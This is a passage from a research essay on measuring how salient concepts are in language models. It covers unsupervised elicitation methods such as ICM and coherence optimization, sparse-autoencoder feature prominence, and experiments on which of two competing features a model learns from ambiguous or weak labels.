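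The ICM authors confirmed to Shrivastava and colleagues that the settings matched those in the paper, and other researchers told Shrivastava's team of similar difficulties. The closest thing to a public reply is a comment below the LessWrong post of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, where a mentor of the follow-up project writes that its results had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The two papers share an author, Fabien Roger, so the revision comes partly from within the original group. Neither the confirmation nor the comment explains why the runs collapsed.

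### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a labelling as

coherence = Σ log₂ P(label n | text n, labels 1 to n − 1)

This is minus the codelength from the probing experiments, computed with the base model instead of the probe. The labels are no longer given, so the method searches for the labels that take the fewest bits to encode using the model.

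In their toy example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else has either mustard or some other sauce on burgers, and either ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with each of the four combinations at 17.5%. Mustard is therefore more common than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair of answers, at 30% against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. A model that answers each question separately can thus miss the most coherent combination.

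ICM's score differs from coherence because it conditions each label on all the others, including later ones. In the sauce example, if only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both foods and the other combinations rose to 24.75% each, mustard and ketchup would be the more coherent pair, at −2.0 bits against −6.6 for mayonnaise. Mutual predictability would still favour mayonnaise because, unlike coherence, it ignores how unlikely a pattern was to begin with. Anyone who has mayonnaise on burgers is certain to have it on fries, so each answer predicts the other perfectly and the sum is zero, against −2 for mustard and ketchup.

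Qiu and colleagues treat coherence as a form of regularization, meaning a penalty on complicated hypotheses that stops a learner from fitting accidents in its data. Suppose N texts chosen at random have gold labels, and a labelling takes L bits to describe. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the labelling's accuracy on those N texts differs from its accuracy on the whole dataset by at most

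√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

If a very coherent labelling agrees with the labels people know, it probably also agrees with the ones they don't know. With 1,000 gold labels and δ = 5%, a labelling of 10 bits can be off by at most 11 points, and one of 100 bits by at most 32.

However, the bound guarantees nothing without gold labels (N = 0), and the most coherent labelling could then be entirely wrong. For this case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining substitutes for the gold labels, because the model has already learned from similar data. They support this with a heuristic argument, not a proof. They do prove that using a pretrained model as the prior gives the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind, but they warn that the prior with the best guarantee may not give the best results. They also haven't compared coherence with other regularizers.

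In their main experiment, a small Llama assistant repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its answers to other problems as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run, usually about halfway through, averaged 45.9%, so the later rounds seem to have lost part of the gain, although picking the best round with hindsight overstates the peak somewhat. Early versions sometimes collapsed, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that the search had moved towards highly coherent but wrong answers. The same thing may have happened in the failed ICM runs. If so, the score in those runs should have kept rising while accuracy fell, which is easy to check.

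### What recovery measures

As an invented example, suppose the model is almost sure that "better" means better written, but on average gives its preferred poem in each pair only a 70% chance of being the better one. Suppose it also considers the rule about the sun a million times less likely, but would apply it with 99% confidence. Labelling the poems by quality then takes about 0.51 bits per pair, while labelling them by the sun takes about 20 bits to single out the rule and hardly anything after that. The sun therefore becomes the more coherent labelling once there are more than about 40 pairs.

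On a large enough dataset, then, even coherence would favour the sun, and mutual predictability would favour it sooner because it leaves out the 20 bits. ICM still did no better than chance, probably because eight random labels and a prompt about good poems gave its search no useful starting point, so it never came near that labelling. A failure to recover a concept can thus mean that some other split is more coherent, or only that the search missed the right one. To tell these apart, researchers could compare the score of the gold labelling with that of the labelling the method found. If the gold labelling scores higher, the search failed, and if it scores lower, some other split is more coherent under the model. This needs gold labels, but only for scoring, and the size of the difference would be more informative than a plain success or failure.

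The poems also show that recovery favours concepts that a model can apply with confidence. Uncertainty about individual texts adds bits, as a probe's errors do, and the total grows with the dataset. With enough texts, recovery could therefore select a trivial but clear-cut concept, such as the length of a reply, even if harmlessness were the most salient concept in the model. A search that starts from the prompt often avoids this in practice, but the result then depends on the search and the prompt's wording as well as on the model.

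Recovery depends most on the data. Adding one word, "Banana" or "Shed", to Chinchilla's prompts made sentiment go from easy to recover to impossible to recover, even though the model and its knowledge of film reviews hadn't changed. Canavan and colleagues later found similar failures in more realistic data with competing features. When the data have no obvious right answer, the method still finds a split. A reader who replicated ICM ran it on a set of everyday moral dilemmas and periodically asked the model to explain its labels. According to its explanations, the labels came to separate restraint and sticking to principles from assertive, duty-bound action. This is only an anecdote, and the explanations may not give the real basis for the labels, but the result is what one would expect from a search for the most coherent split.

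These methods measure whether a concept is the most coherent way, or close to it, for this model to divide this particular dataset. To call honesty or mathematical correctness salient in a model, a researcher would have to recover it from several datasets with different competing features.

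## Prominence in a sparse autoencoder

The results of a label-free method depend heavily on the dataset. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might give more consistent results, because researchers train it on a model's activations over a huge range of ordinary text, before anyone has chosen a task or written a prompt. The SAE learns a dictionary of features, and a concept would count as salient if its matching feature is prominent. But the several ways to measure prominence all depend partly on choices that have little to do with how the model uses the concept.

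### How training selects features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, one per feature. Most of these are zero, and a feature "fires" when its number is above zero. The decoder tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its number:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an assistant model. If every direction has length one, their training minimizes the average of

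loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few features. The largest SAE had 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

A small calculation shows which features are worth having. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length m to the activations whenever it is present, and this vector doesn't overlap with those of other concepts. A feature for it minimizes (m − f)² + λf, so it fires with strength f = m − λ/2. Leaving the concept out would cost m², so the feature lowers the loss by (m − λ/2)² each time it fires. Its average benefit per token is

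frequency × (m − λ/2)²

With λ = 2, a concept of length 2 that appears on one token in 1,000 is worth 0.001. A concept of length 6 that appears on one token in 10,000 is worth 0.0025. An SAE with room for only one of them should represent the second, even though it is ten times rarer.

The penalty also distorts the features' relative strengths. These two features fire at 1 and 5, so the second looks five times as strong as the first when it is really three times as strong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same downward bias. TopK SAEs, a common newer type, limit the number of active features directly by keeping only the k strongest.

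Researchers could measure a concept's prominence by

- presence: whether a dictionary of a given size has a feature for it
- frequency: the share of tokens on which the feature fires
- strength: the average size of f when the feature fires
- variance: the share of the variation in the activations that the concept explains
- classification: how well the feature alone separates texts with the concept from texts without it

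These measures can easily give different results. A concept that shifts the activations by m in a share p of cases contributes a variance of p(1 − p)m². If two concepts shift the activations equally far, one present in half of cases contributes about 25 times as much variance as one present in 1%, even though each might have a single feature that classifies it perfectly.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

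Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not. Larger SAEs covered rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

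The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. The smallest SAE's threshold was around one in a million. A concept that comes up once in five million tokens would probably have a feature in the largest SAE but not in the smallest, although the model is the same. This fits the calculation above, in which a feature's value is proportional to its frequency. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the threshold. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also notes that SAEs miss rare concepts, and proposes specialized SAEs to capture them in particular fields.

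A missing feature is weak evidence that a concept is hard to elicit. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A model can also represent a concept through a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the model's training text or in the SAE's matters more, because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's pretraining text. If the SAE's text matters more, changing it could make a concept look more salient without any change to the model. The study also deliberately used concepts that a single word expresses. The result is hard to extend to concepts like honesty, because the number of times the word "honesty" appears is a poor measure of how often a model has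 to judge whether someone is being honest.

### When a concept doesn't have one feature

A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of the three SAEs became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific. This is called feature splitting. It is often harmless to a person reading the dictionary, but after it no single feature represents the whole concept.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less visible problem. In one SAE for the base model Gemma 2 2B, a feature detected words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires.) But the feature didn't fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. The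 S component was only about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature before switching it off. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released.

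Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Two features would have a total strength of 2, while a single feature pointing along their sum would have a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41 and rebuild the activation just as well. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined feature never adds the "starts with S" direction wrongly, so training moves the autoencoder toward it.

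Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. One was present in 25% of inputs and another in 5%. When the two occurred independently, the SAE recovered both perfectly. When the rarer one occurred only together with the common one, the SAE feature for the common one stopped firing on inputs that contained both, so it fired on 20% of inputs instead of 25%.

The second row of this table is their case, and the other rows are invented extensions of it. In every row, the concept is present in 25% of inputs and the model represents it perfectly.

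| What the dictionary contains | Best feature fires on | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for the concept | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A main feature and one specific feature that absorbs 5% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| A main feature and four specific features that absorb 5% each | 5% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Two features that each cover half | 12.5% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Presence is the same in all four rows, but frequency varies by a factor of five and classification ranges from perfect to poor. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, so it could move a concept from the first row to the third. This should affect very broad concepts, such as truth and helpfulness, the most. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: SAEs recover very sparse features best when these don't overlap, so they tend to recover specific features instead of the general ones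 that overlap with them.

Using several features at once would help with splitting, but the number needed depends on the type of SAE. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 13 of 15 concepts scored best with more than one feature in ReLU SAEs, an older type. When the comparison also included TopK SAEs, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single TopK feature.

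How an SAE represents a concept can depend on the random seed alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with different starting weights. Only 30% of features had a close match in the other SAE for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% did for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single SAE can miss a recognizable concept by chance.

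The features that reappear across runs seem to matter more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than in Llama, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller, at about 16,000 features. Stable features, found in at least 95% of runs, fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, while unstable ones, found in at most 5%, fired on 0.18%. Unstable features more often represented word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs divided up the same information differently.

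The share of training runs in which a concept gets its own feature might therefore be a better measure than its presence in one dictionary. It would average out variation between random seeds, although it would still depend on the dictionary's size.

### SAE features against plain baselines

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should detect those concepts well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AXBENCH* on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter assistant versions of Gemma 2. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept and misleading texts that used a related word in another sense. Methods that needed labels got 144 labelled texts per concept.

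They also steered the models with each method and had another model score the replies from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
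| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The gap between the two SAE rows, 0.695 against 0.917, shows that the dictionaries usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but it was often not the one whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract patterns. Someone who chooses a feature by searching the descriptions for "honesty" could easily be measuring something else.

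Word counting, which doesn't use the language model at all, did about as well as the best SAE feature, so a high classification score may only mean that certain words reveal the concept. Detection is also a poor guide to influence, since choosing features with labels greatly improved detection but slightly reduced steering.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those features alone. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

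SAE features should help when labels are scarce. If a concept has its own feature in a dictionary of 16,384, identifying that feature takes only log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, so a few dozen labels should be enough. Training an ordinary probe means estimating a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which is likely to take more labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of labels from 2 to 1,024. At each size, they picked the best method for each task on validation data and checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on test data. On average, it didn't at any size. With plenty of labels, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. This suggests that most of these concepts don't have one clean feature, or that ordinary probes find the right direction quickly without SAEs.

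They also flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random. Because the validation labels were corrupted too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE probe had no advantage on average. Random errors are an easier test than the systematic errors in weak labels.

The CoLA dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, had more realistic errors. A majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original labels and scored them against the votes. The first used a single feature for ungrammatical text, the second used 128 features, and the third was an ordinary probe. On the sentences where the votes and labels disagreed, the single feature did best and the ordinary probe did worst. A classifier with a single feature has very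 few parameters to fit, so it can't easily learn the labels' mistakes.

Over all sentences, however, the three classifiers agreed with the votes about as often as the original labels did, so if the votes are correct, PGR was close to zero. The single feature must have lost about as much on the correctly labelled sentences as it gained on the mislabelled ones. This is also only one case, which the researchers noticed among 113 datasets.

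A feature can also be much narrower than its score suggests. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences.

### Strong and weak firings

Frequency and average strength count every firing of a feature as evidence of the concept, but many firings aren't. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. People named it after the texts on which it fires most strongly.

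Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, found that the strongest activations are the reliable signal of a concept. They scored each token by how far its activation pointed in the concept's direction, and compared tokens inside passages that expressed the concept with tokens from texts that lacked it. The two sets of scores overlapped a lot, but a small share of the tokens inside the passages scored far higher than nearly all the tokens from the other texts.

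They then predicted that a text contained the concept if any of its tokens passed a very high threshold. With linear directions in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, this gave an F1 of 0.87 on sarcasm, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative method. The alternatives included averaging over tokens, using the last token and asking the model. On emotions in online comments, the F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.37 for the best alternative. The best threshold for emotions usually kept only the top 2 to 10% of the concept's activations. For SAE features the best threshold was less extreme, probably because the sparsity penalty had already removed many weak activations.

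A strength score based on the top few percent of firings would therefore be more meaningful than an average over all firings. Strong firing still doesn't show that the model is using the feature. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The features that contributed most to the answer "sad" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Among the features with the highest average activation, several fired on the marker at the start of the text. The most active of the rest again represented the wish to be alone, but the next two only responded to the words "be" and "alone".

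### Variance and use

A deeper problem with variance is that two properties with the same role in a network can explain very different amounts of it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property had its own output, so both had the same role once the network had computed them. In the layer just before the outputs, however, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

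This is partly because networks learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. There are also more ways to compute a hard property, and a network that mixes them spreads the variance over more directions. Properties present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. But some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

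An SAE inherits this bias because it is trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, and capturing high-variance directions reduces that error most. Lampinen and colleagues warn that it may neglect features that matter to the model's computations. For example, if mathematical correctness is a complicated property and politeness a simple one, politeness could look far more prominent even if the model relies on both equally.

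Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features from their SAEs' reconstructions of GPT-2's activations. Removing stable features reduced the explained variance much more and did more damage to the model's next-token predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. So in a real language model, features that explain more variance also matter more to the model's predictions, at least when compared in large groups. This doesn't show that the same is true for any particular concept.

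The other reply comes from Lampinen and colleagues themselves, who trained new classifiers on the networks' activations, using labels that fitted the easy and the hard property equally well. When both properties predicted the labels closely, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. So although variance may be a poor guide to what a model computes, it may be a reasonable guide to what a new classifier will learn from its activations, which is closer to the intended meaning of salience. When both properties predicted the labels only loosely, though, the classifiers relied on them about equally. Weak labels also fit the intended concept imperfectly, so variance may be less informative in the case where people want to use it.

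*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains dictionaries to find features that matter to the model's behaviour. A concept's prominence in such a dictionary might better reflect how much the model uses it, but would still depend on the dictionary's size.

### No direct test on elicitation yet

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested whether a concept's prominence in an SAE predicts how easily people can elicit it. Two papers come close. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trains small SAEs, with 256 features each, on the activations of models before fine-tuning. It uses changes in those features during fine-tuning as one way to predict emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow data. This measures how much features change during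 training, not how prominent they were beforehand. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to make instruction tuning more data-efficient, but doesn't compare how easy different concepts are to elicit.

SAEs may be more useful for finding competing features than for ranking known concepts. *Position* (2025) argues for using them to discover concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They also discovered this by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, so the SAE wasn't essential. But an SAE whose features already have descriptions makes this kind of check easier to run before training on weak labels.

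## Which concept a model picks up when two fit the data

An SAE can show that several concepts are present in a model's activations, but the conjecture about weak labels depends on which concept the model follows. Researchers can measure this directly by training a model on data that two concepts explain equally well, then testing it on cases where the two concepts imply different labels.

Suppose the training passages are either Spanish code, labelled 1, or English prose, labelled 0. A model could fit these labels by language or by whether the passage is code. We can tell which rule it learned by testing it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules give opposite answers. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a study from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, a model fine-tuned on passages like these sorted new ones by language.

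This design measures dominance more directly than label counts do. Both concepts also apply to the same texts, so differences in dataset difficulty can't explain the result. Researchers still need to check that the model can learn each concept separately.

### Grammar against surface features

*Learning Which Features Matter* used this design in 2020 to study when pretraining makes a model prefer grammar to superficial cues. It paired each of four grammatical properties, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface properties, such as whether the sentence contains "the", to make 20 ambiguous tasks. Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

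Each model's score was the correlation between its answers and the grammatical labels on sentences where the two properties disagreed. The score ranges from 1, if the model always followed grammar, to −1, if it always followed the surface property. A model that follows grammar on three quarters of a balanced test and gives both answers equally often scores 0.5.

When the labels were unambiguous, most of the models could learn nearly every property, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two grammatical properties poorly. With ambiguous labels, only the public version followed grammar with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface property. The models therefore learned to represent grammar long before they tended to follow it, which is the difference between decodability and dominance.

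Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences whose labels matched the grammatical property but contradicted the surface one. The share needed to switch a model to grammar measures how strongly it preferred the surface property. Models pretrained on a billion words mostly switched to grammar at between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and capitalized words, the public version needed only 10 contradicting sentences among 10,000.

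Among the surface properties, the models often used capitalization but rarely used sentence length, and GPT-3 later did not use the length of film reviews either. Length is easy to compute in code, so how simple a property looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a model will use it.

### Predicting which feature a model will use

Lovering and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from measurements made before fine-tuning. In their set-up, a target feature always fits the labels. A spurious feature usually fits them too, but some training examples have the spurious feature without the target and carry the label 0. The share of these examples is the evidence against the spurious feature. They measured the codelength of each feature, training the whole model instead of a probe, and defined

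relative extractability = codelength of the spurious feature / codelength of the target feature

A ratio above one means the target is easier to extract.

They first trained a small network on lists of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was whether the list contained a 2. When the target was whether the list contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned to ignore the 2 even though only 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

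The main experiment used 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share of examples that had to contradict the spurious feature for a fine-tuned model to become almost perfect. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models tended to need fewer such examples when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. When the target was the easier of the two, models could learn it even if no examples contradicted the spurious feature.

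This is good evidence that extractability predicts dominance, because the codelengths don't depend on which feature the model ends up using. But the 20 pairs covered only three grammatical phenomena, and the correlation was weakest for GPT-2, the most similar of the four models to today's base models. Lovering and colleagues also note that they haven't shown causation. They suggest testing for it by making a feature more extractable through extra training, then checking whether the model needs less evidence to use it.

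In these experiments, a model may rely on an imperfect feature that is easy to extract instead of a perfect one that is hard to extract. This tendency could help with weak labels, because the student should favour the truth over the supervisor's rule if the truth is sufficiently easier to extract.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained with a reward instead of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive continuations when the prompt had the target feature and negative ones when it didn't. In one task, each prompt began with a score out of ten. The target feature was a score above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the score.

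For the easiest target, GPT-2 earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, even though no training prompts had contradicted that feature. To do the same for three harder targets, it needed contradicting prompts to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. Results on prompts with only the target feature were mixed, and for most tasks adding contradicting prompts didn't reliably help. For the hardest target, a large share of contradicting prompts also made GPT-2 do badly on prompts with both features, perhaps because it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed to learn the basic task, which is reasonable but may make the pattern look cleaner than it is.

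### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Si and colleagues ran the few-shot version with 16 ambiguous examples per prompt. On the reviews, base GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to length. They also tested pairs of sentences, where the usual task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Each competing feature was a simpler property of the pair. The table gives the share of test cases in which GPT-3 followed the competing feature instead.

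| Competing feature | Base GPT-3 | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Whether the sentences share their words | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Whether the second sentence is longer | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Whether the second sentence contains a negation | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The base model usually sorted by the source of the text, while the instruction-trained version favored the intended task in every row. The two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so the shift may not be due to instruction training alone. The base model may also have been unable to judge, after only 16 examples, whether one sentence followed from another. It would then sort by source because it couldn't do the intended task. The unambiguous tests in *Learning Which Features Matter* were meant to rule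 this out.

On online comments, neither version clearly preferred toxicity to the alternatives, which included the gender or religion a comment mentioned and its length.

Strong preferences were hard to reverse. Meaningful label words made the instruction-trained version sort texts by whether they were government writing or fiction 67 percentage points more often, but made it slightly less likely to sort by length. For the base model, adding a short explanation after each example worked about as well as replacing half of the examples with unambiguous ones, and either change raised the use of the intended feature by 13 to 19 points on average.

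### Competing features without labels

The label-free methods have the same ambiguity, because only the prompt indicates which feature to use. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with planted words and opinions. Canavan and colleagues later tested more methods on more realistic features, running most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Three of the methods used prompts with no examples, examples with random labels, or bootstrapped examples. Others trained a probe with CCS or PCA. Another method, easy-to-hard generalization, trained a probe on labelled statements from an easy task, comparing the sizes of two numbers, and then tested it on harder statements.

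On GSM8K, each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution and asked whether the first was more correct. Canavan and colleagues then made one solution, chosen at random, stand out:

- A sentence mentioned that a professor had given the same answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- The solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
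- The solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's agreement is more salient than punctuation or tense. The 10-point drop may also be partly due to the agreement normally being good evidence. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school mathematics problem is usually right, so using it helps a model predict the text, while exclamation marks are almost unrelated to whether the arithmetic is correct.

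The political statements came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, only the PCA ensembles described below stopped following political leaning. The result was similar for comments on news articles: when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

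Missing knowledge could explain some of this. Political leaning is often obvious from a statement's wording, while checking a politician's claim may require facts that an 8-billion-parameter model never learned.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train a probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and the usual supervised loss for the easy one, in the hope that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or PCA components. In one version, each new probe was reversed if it disagreed with the current ensemble on most of the texts. In another, a probe's weight was proportional to

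e^((AUROC on the easy task − 0.5) / 0.1)

With this formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that the PCA ensembles avoided picking up political leaning on the political statements but didn't avoid picking up toxicity on the news comments. Normalizing clusters separately, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes, didn't appreciably help with the professor's answers. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that their scores varied equally reduced accuracy.

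The study also tested training sets in which one answer was rare or missing. The methods had to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands after seeing unlabelled examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalization, which doesn't use those examples. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. The methods did poorly even on balanced data, and Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to competing features such as answer length.

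Training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA probes significantly worse on GSM8K, as expected. When every solution is correct, every text ending in "True" is right and every text ending in "False" is wrong, so subtracting the average for each ending should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. Training only on incorrect solutions should have the same effect, but those probes did as well as probes trained on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

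Finally, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of an equal mixture of both sets of scores

Relative confidence is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 1 if the opinions all get about the same score, near the average for the mathematics. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. CCS had partly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct, so here too it picked up political leaning instead of truth, even though half of the data was mathematics.

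### An independent measure of strength

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that label-free methods picked up political leaning instead of factual correctness because leaning is more salient, but this explanation is circular without an independent measure of salience. Researchers could, for example, measure the codelengths of both concepts on the same statements before running any label-free method. If correctness had the shorter codelength and the methods still picked up leaning, extractability would be the wrong explanation. If probes trained on gold labels couldn't learn correctness at all, the model would probably lack the knowledge, and relative salience wouldn't be the issue.

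The Redwood Research study comes closest to providing such a measure. It tested 37 properties of text against each other in 663 pairs. The properties included language, hedging, lying and a planted random string. Each pair gave two contests because its properties can be combined in two ways. Spanish, for example, can go with code or with prose. The study compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

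The results fitted a simple formula, similar to the rating system in chess:

average log odds in favour of feature A over feature B = strength of A − strength of B

The average is over texts where the two features disagree. If language had a strength of 12 and code a strength of 5, the 7-nat difference would mean odds of about 1,100 to one in favour of language. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. This makes it less circular to explain a feature's win by its strength, since the strength can be estimated from its results against other features.

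For probes, the study also found a measure that needs no contests. Suppose the presence or absence of feature A adds or subtracts a vector a from a text's average activations, and feature B does the same with a vector b. In the ambiguous training data, one class has +a + b and the other has −a − b, so a strongly regularized probe points roughly along a + b. Its score for a text with A but not B is

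(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

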